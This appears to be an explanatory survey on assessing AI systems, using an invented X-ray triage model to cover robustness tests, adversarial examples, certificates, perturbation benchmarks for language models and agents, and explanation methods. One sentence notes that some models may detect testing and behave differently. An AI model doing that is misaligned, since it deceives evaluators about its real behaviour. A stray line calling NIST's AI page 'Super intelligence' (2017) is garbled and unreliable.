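# Robustness Testing, Explainability and Ethics in the Assessment of AI Systems

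## Three questions about one AI system

Assessing an AI system means checking a stated claim about it against evidence and a criterion for passing. Developers, buyers, auditors and regulators all do this, and many of the claims they check concern robustness, explainability or ethics. Robustness is about whether the system keeps working when conditions change, explainability is about why it produces its outputs, and ethics is about whether its effects on people and society are acceptable. Since 2019, expert groups and standards bodies have tended to list all three under trustworthiness, although a test that settles one may provide no evidence about the other two.

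### What a trained model is

Most current AI systems contain a machine learning model, a mathematical construct that computes an output, such as a prediction, a label or a piece of text, from input data. Training sets the model's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, which determine the output for each input. In the simplest case, a program runs the model on an example with a known answer, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next example. No engineer writes down the rule that the finished model applies. Training is powerful at extracting correlations from complex data, but there is no strong guarantee that these correlations match real causes, according to *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a report for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research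 Centre (JRC).

Programmers write a conventional program from a specification, so a tester can check its functions one at a time, and a function that works on one input will work on similar ones. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, pointed out that a trained network has no separate functions to count. It performs one "large fuzzy function", such as recognising objects in pictures, and the nearest thing to a specification is the data set. It may also succeed on one picture and fail on another that a person would regard as the same task. They propose that people who know the application split the data into meaningful parts and score each part separately. A pedestrian detector, for example, could be scored separately for different types of pedestrian and different weather.

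Kuwajima and Ishikawa also distinguished three kinds of data that are easily confused. Developers use training data to design the model. Test data, which should be new to the model, represent what its users require of it. Operational data are the inputs the system receives in use. A test score measures performance on the test data, and it applies to operational data only to the extent that the two are similar. The two often differ, because the training data came from another place or because the world has changed since. A difference between training data and operational data is usually called distribution shift. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists changes in data over time among the risks that distinguish AI from older software, because such changes can affect how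 a system works in ways that are hard to understand.

### A model that flags urgent X-rays

In this invented example, a hospital has more chest X-rays than its radiologists can read immediately, so it uses a model that marks some images as urgent and moves them to the front of the queue. The developers trained the model on older images from the hospital, then tested it on 10,000 other images from the same hospital, 1,000 of which radiologists had judged to be urgent.

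| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Model does not flag it | 100 | 8,100 | 8,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the model flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it does not flag, here 8,100 of 9,000, also 90%. The model misses 100 urgent cases and raises 900 false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong.

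Its overall accuracy, the share of all images it sorts correctly, is also 90%. But a program that never flagged anything would be useless and still be right on 9,000 of the 10,000 images. "The model is 90% accurate" is therefore a poor claim to assess, even though it is true.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assessment

How much the radiologists rely on the flags may not reflect how good the model is. They may rely on a bad model because its last twenty flags happened to be right, or ignore a good one after a single embarrassing miss. *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020), a technical report from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines trust as the degree of confidence users and others have that a system will behave as intended, and trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

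The second definition is useful mainly for the word "verifiable". Its reference to expectations is more awkward, because a hospital that expects little is easy to satisfy, and patients who have never heard of the model have no expectations of it. A safer definition is that trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make it right to rely on a system, however much people actually trust it.

Assessment tests whether a system has those qualities. The standards use a closely related term, "validation", which means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. For the X-ray model, the claim might be that it finds urgent cases well enough to sort the queue at this hospital. The evidence is the test on 10,000 images. The model would pass if the criterion were a sensitivity of at least 85%, but would fail on the same evidence if the criterion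 were 95%. The intended use matters just as much. A model that is good enough to sort a queue, where a radiologist eventually reads every image, may be far from good enough to send patients home with their images unread.

It is harder to say where the criterion should come from, and the general frameworks mostly don't provide one. ISO/IEC left specifying levels of trustworthiness outside the scope of its report. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the US framework that sets out the qualities of a trustworthy system, leaves both the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgement. Somebody closer to the system therefore has to decide what counts as passing under each of the frameworks' headings.

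### Three questions about the X-ray model

Will the model perform as well at another hospital? The second hospital may have different scanners, older patients and different ways of positioning them. The table above does not describe its images. To answer the question, someone must decide which property has to stay stable (such as sensitivity), how far it may fall, and which changes the test will cover. Robustness, defined so that it can be tested, is the stability of a chosen property of a system, within a set tolerance, under a specified range of changes. NIST defines it more loosely as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, but also expects the system to perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings, which a purely statistical definition would not require.

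A radiologist who opens a flagged image also needs to know why the model flagged that patient. Further testing at a hundred hospitals would give more reliable error rates, but these describe groups of patients. From them, the radiologist can infer only that about half the flags at this hospital are false alarms. It would help to know what in the image produced the flag, perhaps a shadow at the base of the lung or a technician's label in the corner that has nothing to do with the patient's health. Explainability is the degree to which people can obtain correct and usable reasons for a system's outputs. Reasons must be both correct and usable because a reason can be easy to understand but false, or true but too complicated to act on. NIST uses three separate terms: transparency for what happened in the system, explainability for how it reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did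 so and what the output means to the user. Here, "explainability" covers both the how and the why.

Another question is whether the model should decide whom doctors see first. If doctors read all the flagged images first, the 100 urgent patients whom the model misses will wait behind 900 people who could safely have waited. This may still be a great improvement if the hospital used to read images in order of arrival, because the other 900 urgent patients now get attention sooner. But whether the arrangement is acceptable also depends on whether the 100 belong disproportionately to one group, whether staff can overrule the order, and who is responsible when someone is harmed by waiting. A better model would reduce both kinds of error but leave most of these questions unresolved. An ethical assessment addresses them by examining whom a system affects, how, and whether its use is justified.

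An AI system can do well on one question and badly on another. NIST's examples of undesirable systems include some that are highly secure but unfair, and others that are accurate but opaque. Improving one quality can also worsen another, and this trade-off becomes pressing when someone has to combine the findings into a decision.

### How the questions came to share one list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) shaped much of the European version of the combined list. The European Commission set up the group, which published a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. People must be able to oversee the system and make their own informed decisions. The system must be technically robust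 and safe, protect privacy and use well-managed data, be transparent, and treat people fairly and without discrimination. The last two requirements concern the good of society and the environment, and accountability for what the system does.

The JRC and ISO/IEC reports followed in 2020. NIST released its framework in January 2023, with its own list of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system is "valid and reliable", which roughly means that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. The other six characteristics are safety, security (paired with resilience), accountability (paired with transparency), explainability (paired with interpretability), privacy protection, and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. The two lists overlap a good deal but do not match entry for entry, and the three questions appear at different levels in each document.

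| Source | Will it hold up? | Why this output? | Is its use acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | One of three components, and one of seven requirements | Part of the transparency requirement | The "ethical" component, and most of the other requirements |
| Hamon and colleagues | Under reliability | Under transparency | Fairness and accountability, as connected concerns |
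| ISO/IEC | Main text | Main text | Bias and accountability in the main text, societal issues in an annex |
| NIST | Part of "valid and reliable" | A characteristic of its own | Chiefly the entries on accountability, privacy and fairness |

Robustness has the most secure place of the three. NIST includes it under "valid and reliable", one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, rather than listing it separately. NIST treats that characteristic as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the others. However, it puts deliberate attacks on a model under "secure and resilient", so the US framework splits robustness between two entries. Hamon and colleagues cover both parts under reliability, which they describe as a model's capacity to avoid failure, whether the cause is an unusual case or a malicious person.

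The documents differed more on where to place explanation. The European group made it part of transparency, alongside traceability and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. NIST listed it separately. Hamon and colleagues went further and argued that it was connected to robustness. They described transparency, reliability and data protection as complementary topics, and called explainability and robustness "largely intertwined", reasoning that engineers commonly establish a system's reliability by understanding its mechanism. This is hard to dispute for engineering in general, but it applies to trained models only if the available explanations correctly describe the mechanism. In the same report, they conceded that deep learning models are often too complex for people to inspect. In 2020, using explanations to establish robustness was therefore at least as much a hope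 as an established method.

Ethics is the hardest material to fit into documents that engineers wrote for engineers. The ISO/IEC report discusses bias, accountability and stakeholders' values in its main text, but puts its survey of work on societal issues in a one-page annex. The annex is labelled "informative", meaning that it sets no requirements, but that is true of the whole technical report, so the annex's length is better evidence of the difficulty. Kuwajima and Ishikawa met the same difficulty when they tried to map the European requirements onto SQuaRE, an established family of standards for software quality. SQuaRE already covered economic, health and environmental risk but not risk to human autonomy, so they proposed adding it and widening "usability" to include explainability and human control.

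Listing a requirement also does not show whether a system meets it. The European group piloted a checklist for its requirements with organisations in the second half of 2019 and issued a final version for self-assessment in July 2020. One question in the pilot version, under resilience to attack, is whether the team assessed the kinds of attack to which the system could be vulnerable. A team can truthfully answer yes even if it found the system vulnerable to all of them. The checklist is useful as a prompt, but a claim about the system also needs a result and a pass mark to compare it with.

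None of these lists is final. NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's programme page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. All of those deletions fall on the societal side of the framework. At the end of September 2026, the framework still appeared under its existing name on NIST's main AI page, which the agency now titles *Super intelligence* (2017). These voluntary texts are separate from binding law and formal standards.

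### Two meanings of "ethics"

The 2019 guidelines use "ethics" in two senses. In the title, it covers every requirement on the list. A fallback plan for a system that breaks down is therefore an ethical matter, because it is part of the requirement on technical robustness. In the formula "lawful, ethical and robust", ethics is one of three components, separate from robustness. Later work has the same ambiguity. Hamon and colleagues discuss transparency, reliability and data protection, then refer to fairness and accountability as "other ethical concerns", which implies that the first group is ethical too. NIST's list has no entry called "ethics".

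Because "ethics" has two meanings, a supplier who announces that the X-ray model has passed an ethics assessment might mean that somebody examined its effects on patients, or that somebody checked its defences against hackers. From here on, "trustworthiness" refers to the whole list, and "ethics" refers only to the question of whom a system affects, how, and whether its use is justified. The other two questions still involve moral choices. For example, a hospital that accepts a sensitivity of 90% when it could have insisted on 95% accepts 100 missed patients instead of 50.

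## What robustness means and what testing it can show

The X-ray model found 90% of urgent cases at the hospital where its developers trained it, and a second hospital wants to know whether that figure will hold for its own patients. The question "Is the model robust?" is too vague to test. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of how machine learning researchers use the word, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that robustness is always a relation between something that stays stable and something that changes. A test has to specify all four parts of their definition.

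| Part | Meaning | For the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property that has to stay stable | Sensitivity, which is 90% at the first hospital |
| Modifier | The thing that changes | The scanner |
| Domain | The range of changes that counts | The three scanners at the second hospital |
| Tolerance | How far the target may move | 5 percentage points |

A target T is robust to a modifier if d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every setting m in the domain. Here Tₘ is the target's value at setting m, d measures the difference between T and Tₘ, and α is the tolerance.

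The condition applies to every setting, however rare. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 88% on scanner A, 86% on scanner B and 79% on scanner C. If C takes only 2% of the urgent images and A and B share the rest equally, the average fall is only about 3 points, but the model still fails the condition because its sensitivity falls by 11 points on scanner C. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its likelihood and can therefore produce a reassuring estimate even when an unlikely scenario is disastrous. The hospital could reasonably narrow the domain by keeping scanner C's images away from the model. It could also raise the tolerance, although who should decide this is partly an ethical matter.

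*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) condenses the definition into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what? It compares two studies that look almost identical. Both used a convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, to detect disease in medical images, and both measured AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. But one team attacked a kidney-cancer classifier with six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths, while the other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Either team could report a "robust" model, but that result would barely help answer the other team's question.

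### Accuracy, generalisation and security

Robustness is a limit on how much performance changes, whatever its level, so a system can be robust without being accurate. For example, a program that never flags an X-ray has a sensitivity of 0% at every hospital, so its sensitivity is perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote accept this consequence and add that analysing a model's robustness only makes sense once the model works well enough under its original conditions.

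Researchers usually use "generalisation" to mean success on new examples from the same source as the training data. The 10,000 test images measured this, because they were new to the model but came from the same hospital. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call such generalisation necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Some researchers also use "out-of-distribution generalisation" to mean success on data from other sources, which sounds like robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that researchers usually use this term without specifying the other sources or how far performance may fall, so it is unclear what would count as failure.

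Security and robustness overlap when someone deliberately manipulates an AI system's inputs. Security also covers stolen passwords and leaked patient records, which need not change the system's outputs, while a new scanner can threaten robustness without any attacker. In its guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says that the two depend on each other. Cybersecurity protects a system's outputs from manipulated inputs, and robustness measures should keep the cybersecurity measures working over time.

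### Natural corruptions and shifted data

The most direct test changes the inputs in ways that could happen by accident. The tester freezes the model and measures the target on unaltered images to get a baseline. The tester then either alters copies of those images (blurring, darkening or adding noise, often at several levels of severity) or collects new images from somewhere else, such as the second hospital. Finally, the tester runs the model on these images and compares the result with the baseline and the tolerance.

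Ben Braiek and Khomh list several ways to express the comparison. The simplest is a ratio, R = A(altered) / A(clean), where A is accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, but so does one that falls from 50% to 45%, so the ratio means little without the starting accuracy. Another measure, corruption error, compares the model's errors on each type and severity of corruption with those of AlexNet, an older image model used as a common reference. "Effective robustness" is the accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the clean score would predict, based on a large set of other models. It is probably the fairest of these for comparing models, because it doesn't reward a model merely for being more accurate overall.

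These comparisons assume that the change does not alter the correct answer. AESIA's worked example is a system that detects false reports. The tester picks equal numbers of true and false reports, makes new versions by randomly changing 5% of the words, and measures how much the outputs vary. But changing one word can change a report's meaning, and a different output may then be correct. Data from another place can cause the same problem. In the tuberculosis study, the Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American labels recorded features associated with it. A fall in AUROC could therefore come from differences in the patients, the machines or the meaning of "positive".

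Small samples also make robustness hard to measure. If the second hospital can supply only 50 urgent X-rays and the model flags 43 of them, its measured sensitivity is 86%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. That is too imprecise to tell whether the model stayed within a tolerance of 5 points.

### Searching for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Before searching for one, the tester has to define "slightly". *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, describes three common measures of how much an image has changed. L0 is the number of values that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treating each as a list of numbers. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The tester chooses one measure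 and sets a maximum distance, ε.

With full access to the model (a "white-box" attack), a typical search program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's score. It changes the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, brings the image back within ε of the original if it has moved further than that, and repeats until the output changes or the program reaches its step limit. A "black-box" attacker cannot see inside the model and has to learn from its outputs or from a substitute model.

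A successful search is conclusive, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and see the error, but when a search fails, a better one might still have succeeded. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, notes that many defences appeared to work until somebody improved the attack, and that adversarial changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance. A model may therefore cope with thousands of noisy X-rays and still fail on one that a search program finds easily. The search looks for the worst case within the chosen distance, so none of this requires a malicious person.

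### Random sampling

If the worst case is too strict a standard, the tester can estimate how often the model fails. Suppose that in each trial the tester picks an X-ray at random, changes its brightness by a random amount within an agreed range, and checks whether the flag changes. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the tester runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

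If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a model that passes all 3,000 trials on images with altered brightness, the bound is 0.1%. This bound is easy to misuse because it applies only to the kinds of brightness change that the tester sampled, at the frequencies the tester chose. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 images from 300 patients are not, because a model that fails on one image of a patient will probably fail on the others. Even a valid bound of 0.1% allows up to 100 failures a year at a hospital that takes 100,000 images. The bound also offers almost no assurance against an attacker, who will not choose changes at random.

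### Certificates

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated range alters the output. Brau and colleagues describe three main ways to obtain one.

The first, formal verification, translates the network and the permitted changes into a system of constraints, then uses a solver to prove that no permitted change alters the output. A "complete" verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists. For common types of network this problem is NP-complete, so the computation can become impractically long as networks grow. Most recent verifiers therefore solve an easier, approximate version and sometimes return "unknown".

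Developers can also build the network so that its scores change by at most L times the change in the input, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A small change to the input then cannot close a large gap between the top two scores, so the answer stays the same. For L2 distance, the guaranteed radius is the gap divided by √2 × L. If the X-ray model gives "urgent" a score of 2.0 and "not urgent" a score of 0.6, and L is 1, the radius is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. Calculating the radius takes a single run of the model.

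Randomised smoothing works with almost any model but needs many runs. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p under this noise, nothing within L2 distance R of the original image can change the majority answer, where

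R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R ≈ 0.64. If p is 0.5, the radius is zero. More noise increases σ but also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p, so adding noise eventually stops helping. The tester can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, which is why the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also applies to the majority vote, not to the original model on its own, so a hospital would have to use the voting version to benefit from it.

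Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees a stable output, not a correct one. If the model confidently misses a collapsed lung in an image, the certificate guarantees that the model will also miss it in every slightly different version of that image.

### What attacks and certificates show together

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly and for which no permitted change alters its answer. Measuring it exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, but attacks can give an upper bound and certificates a lower one.

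Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds a damaging change for 80 of those 900. The attack may have missed damaging changes for some of the other 820, so robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is at most 82%. A certification method then guarantees 640 of the correct answers, so robust accuracy is at least 64%. The remaining 180 of the 820 are undecided. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better certification method could raise the lower one. The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if they use the same model, distance measure and ε.

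Published comparisons do not always meet that condition. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares robustness under attack with certified accuracy for systems that detect attacks on computer networks. Robustness under attack was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points, as expected when one is an upper bound and the other a lower bound. But the attack figures covered only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figures covered all inputs, and the two used different distance measures. The paper presents the comparison as a consistency check, and the results can support little more than that.

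### Recent results for images, text and agents

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best certified results for image models with a limited Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, its largest model classified 92.7% of unaltered test images correctly. The model was both correct and certified on 81.7% of the images at an L2 distance of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These distances are very small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and a change of 36/255 spread equally across them would move each by less than one step.

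Larger photographs are much harder. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a model with 2 billion parameters was right on 57.0% of unaltered images and had certified correct answers for 41.2% under changes up to a distance of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained a version for a distance of 1, these figures fell to 41.0% and 22.4%, so protection against larger changes lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points. Even 57.0% is far below what image models without certificates achieve. But these networks kept improving as they grew, whereas earlier certified networks had gained little from extra size.

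For language models, the usual test is to change the wording or layout of a question without changing its meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, irrelevant context and paraphrases to eight standard benchmarks. Judges checked a set of the altered questions for the problem raised by AESIA's example and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The paper tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, it took the most damaging change in each of four groups and averaged the losses. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points, GPT-5 lost 5.1 and the small Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may exaggerate its weakness. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

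The effect on rankings is arguably more worrying than the losses. A single type of change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so a buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard may get one that ranks first partly because it suits the benchmark's punctuation. Paraphrases did little harm to most models, but another language model wrote them and may have made the questions tidier than a person would. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under the most damaging word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

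Romanou and colleagues also separated hard questions from unstable answers. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

where V(item) is the variance between questions and V(prompt) is the average variance between versions of the same question. Imagine two models that both score 50%. One is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so all of its variance is V(item). The other is right on half the versions of every question, so all of its variance is V(prompt). An ordinary benchmark score cannot tell them apart. In most of the open-weight models, V(prompt) made up roughly half of the total, and in the commercial ones more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits, since Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and could not separate the effect of wording from the models' own randomness.

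*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a larger gap, of up to 76 accuracy points, between formats with the same meaning. Because that is an extreme case and the *Brittlebench* figures are averages, comparing them does not show how much models have improved.

Agents are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools and reacting to the results, which gives errors more places to enter. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps or the descriptions of the tools. In each case they removed something, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, which gave twelve kinds of change. They ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with every task in its original form and in twelve altered ones. These are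 some of the scores on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the original tasks but lost almost half of it. Kimi-K3 was the most robust but had the lowest score on the original tasks. It was less stable on the other benchmark, Toolathlon, which involves everyday software, where it lost 28.1%. Models that rank higher on a separate index of general capability tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. With only 25 tasks per benchmark, small differences between models mean little, though a fall from 88 to 47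 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other studies of agents seem to disagree about how serious the problem is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that most models recover reliably from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses, scoring close to the maximum of 1 on one benchmark. It also reports that rephrased instructions caused marked drops for several models on another benchmark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that testers calculate such scores by dividing accuracy on the altered tasks by accuracy on the original ones and capping the result at 1. In *OccuBench* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks under normal conditions but only 53.9% when tools silently returned incomplete data.

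"Robust to faults" is too broad a claim for an agent unless the tester says which faults. *OccuBench* separated obvious faults, such as timeouts, from silent ones, such as missing fields. Across nine models, average completion was 62.6% with obvious faults and 53.4% with silent ones. An error message prompts the agent to try again, but incomplete data look like an ordinary answer. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern. In their tests, rewriting a tool's description did roughly four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. They also examined 30 runs across 13 tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original, and found that it had rarely questioned the altered information.

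### Why robustness everywhere is impossible

All these results are averages or shares, so they don't show that a model's behaviour is robust on every realistic input. Hornischer (2026) proved in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that, under fairly natural assumptions, no useful behaviour can be that robust.

Take "flags the image as urgent" as the behaviour. The theorem assumes that:

- realistic inputs form a connected set, so that one can gradually turn any realistic X-ray into any other without passing through an unrealistic one;
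- two inputs are relevantly similar if the distance between them is less than some fixed ε greater than zero;
- a behaviour is trustworthy only if it is robust everywhere, meaning that whenever the model shows it on one input, the model also shows it on every relevantly similar input.

It follows that a trustworthy behaviour occurs either on all realistic inputs or on none.

To see why, suppose that flagging is trustworthy and that the model flags image s but not image s′. Because the set is connected, there is a continuous path of realistic images from s to s′. We can pick images s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along this path, starting at s₀ = s and ending at sₙ = s′, with each less than ε from the next. The model flags s₀. Flagging is robust everywhere and s₁ is within ε of s₀, so the model must also flag s₁. The same argument applies to each later step, so the model must flag sₙ. But sₙ is s′, which the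 model does not flag, so flagging cannot be trustworthy.

A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. For a path 100 units long, 201 equal steps are enough if ε is 0.5, and 20,001 are enough if ε is 0.005. Letting the model answer "unsure" would not help either, because there would still be a boundary between "urgent" and "unsure". Any model that treats some inputs differently from others has a boundary, and flagged images just beside it cannot have a safety margin of ε.

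The theorem rules out a fixed margin around every realistic input the model could receive. This is compatible with the certificates above, since each covers the surroundings of one image. A model could even have a certificate for every image in a finite test set. The theorem matters most for anyone considering a contract clause such as "the system shall be robust to all changes smaller than ε".

The assumption about connected inputs is the easiest to challenge. If realistic inputs fall into separate clusters with gaps of at least ε between them, a model can treat each cluster differently and still be robust everywhere. Some tasks may have such gaps, but it seems unlikely that urgent X-rays do, since a faint shadow on a lung can become gradually denser.

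Hornischer's main theorem drops this assumption and any particular definition of robustness, and relies on four principles. The first is that a model shows any behaviour it shows robustly. The second is that trustworthy behaviour is robust. The third is that if the model does not show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly does not show it. The fourth is that if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the claim that no small change can trick the model into it. Together these imply that trustworthy behaviour has no boundary, meaning that if the model shows it on any input similar to a given one, it shows it on all inputs similar to that one. The proof reinterprets Fitch's paradox, a result in the logic of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

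He then considers two weaker notions of robustness. One requires every input on which the model shows the behaviour to have some margin greater than zero, but lets the margin shrink towards the boundary. This breaks the chain argument, because the steps may have to become smaller and smaller and never reach the other side. However, this standard is far too easy to satisfy, and even a badly trained classifier meets it. A typical neural network computes a continuous score, so if it flags every image with a score above 0.9, every flagged image has some margin, perhaps smaller than a computer can represent.

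The other notion is probabilistic. A behaviour is robust at an input if the model would show it on a randomly chosen similar input with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7. Closer inputs are more likely to be chosen. One of Hornischer's examples uses a normal distribution around the input, much like the noise in randomised smoothing. He considers this notion the more promising, though not yet satisfactory, because it allows useful behaviour and still excludes classifiers that are too unstable near the boundary. Oddly, an input can count as "robustly flagged" when the model does not flag it, provided that the model flags most of the input's neighbours. The notion also has to give up one of the four principles to avoid the impossibility result. In his example, the model does not robustly fail to show the behaviour on any input.

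Hornischer also extends the main theorem to explainability by replacing "the model robustly shows this behaviour" with "we can explain why the model shows this behaviour". A behaviour is then explainable if we can explain it whenever it occurs. If the other principles hold and explainability is not trivial, the third principle must fail. There would then be some explainable behaviour that the model sometimes does not show, but whose absence nobody could ever explain. For the X-ray model, this might mean that doctors could always get an explanation for a flag but never for the absence of one. He presents this only as an outlook, and it is less convincing than the theorem about robustness, partly because it assumes that anyone who can explain an output can also explain why they can explain it.

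### What a pass leaves open

If the X-ray model's sensitivity stays within 5 points on all three scanners, the second hospital has good evidence about those scanners but very little about a fourth. A longer list of tests helps, but Freiesleben and Grote point out that every model's performance drops under some conditions, so no list can cover everything. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use.

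The scores also do not show why a model performs well or badly. If sensitivity falls on scanner C, the cause could be lower contrast, sicker patients or a different way of labelling images, and the tester would need further experiments that change one of these at a time. If the model passes, it may be relying on an irrelevant mark that appears at both hospitals. Researchers have found other medical models that rely on such marks.

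Finally, the hospital may have chosen the wrong target. If the model still flags 900 of 1,000 urgent images at the second hospital, but now also flags 3,600 of the 9,000 that are not urgent, its sensitivity is unchanged and it passes the test. But four out of five flags are now false alarms, and urgent patients have to wait behind thousands of non-urgent ones.

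## How explanations of AI outputs are produced and checked

An explanation might show why the X-ray model's sensitivity falls on scanner C, for example by revealing that the model relies on a mark that only some scanners leave on the image. But nobody can tell whether an explanation is correct from how it looks, so explanations need to be tested too.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

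The hospital example illustrates NIST's distinction between transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency might mean telling patients that a model sorts the queue and where its training images came from. Explainability would cover how the model scored a particular image. Interpretability would cover what a flag means, which is that a radiologist should look at the image soon, not that the patient has a particular disease.

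Machine learning researchers often use "interpretability" differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A large neural network has almost no interpretability in this sense, even if the hospital clearly explains what a flag means.

ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledged the confusion in TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025, and chose "explainability" as the umbrella term. It defined explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A medical system can therefore be explainable to its engineers but not to patients.

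The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it played any part. The draft allows an explanation to express either. Suppose the model flags an image because of a scanner mark, and separate software then points to a shadow on the lung. The shadow could count as a justification because it may be an excellent reason to flag the image. But someone who wants to know what the model did needs the rationale, which here is the scanner mark.

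### Explanations for different people

| Audience | Decision to make | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to repair | Features that drive the errors across many images |
| Radiologist | How much weight to give a flag | The part of the image that raised its score |
| Patient | Whether to contest the result | Plain reasons, and what would have changed the result |
| Auditor | Whether the supplier's claims are true | The method, its settings and evidence that it works |

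The developer mostly needs a global explanation, which describes how the model typically works. The radiologist and the patient need a local explanation, which covers a single output. An auditor may need both, and a way to check them. Outside medicine, the person affected may also have a legal right to reasons, as US loan applicants do when a lender turns them down.

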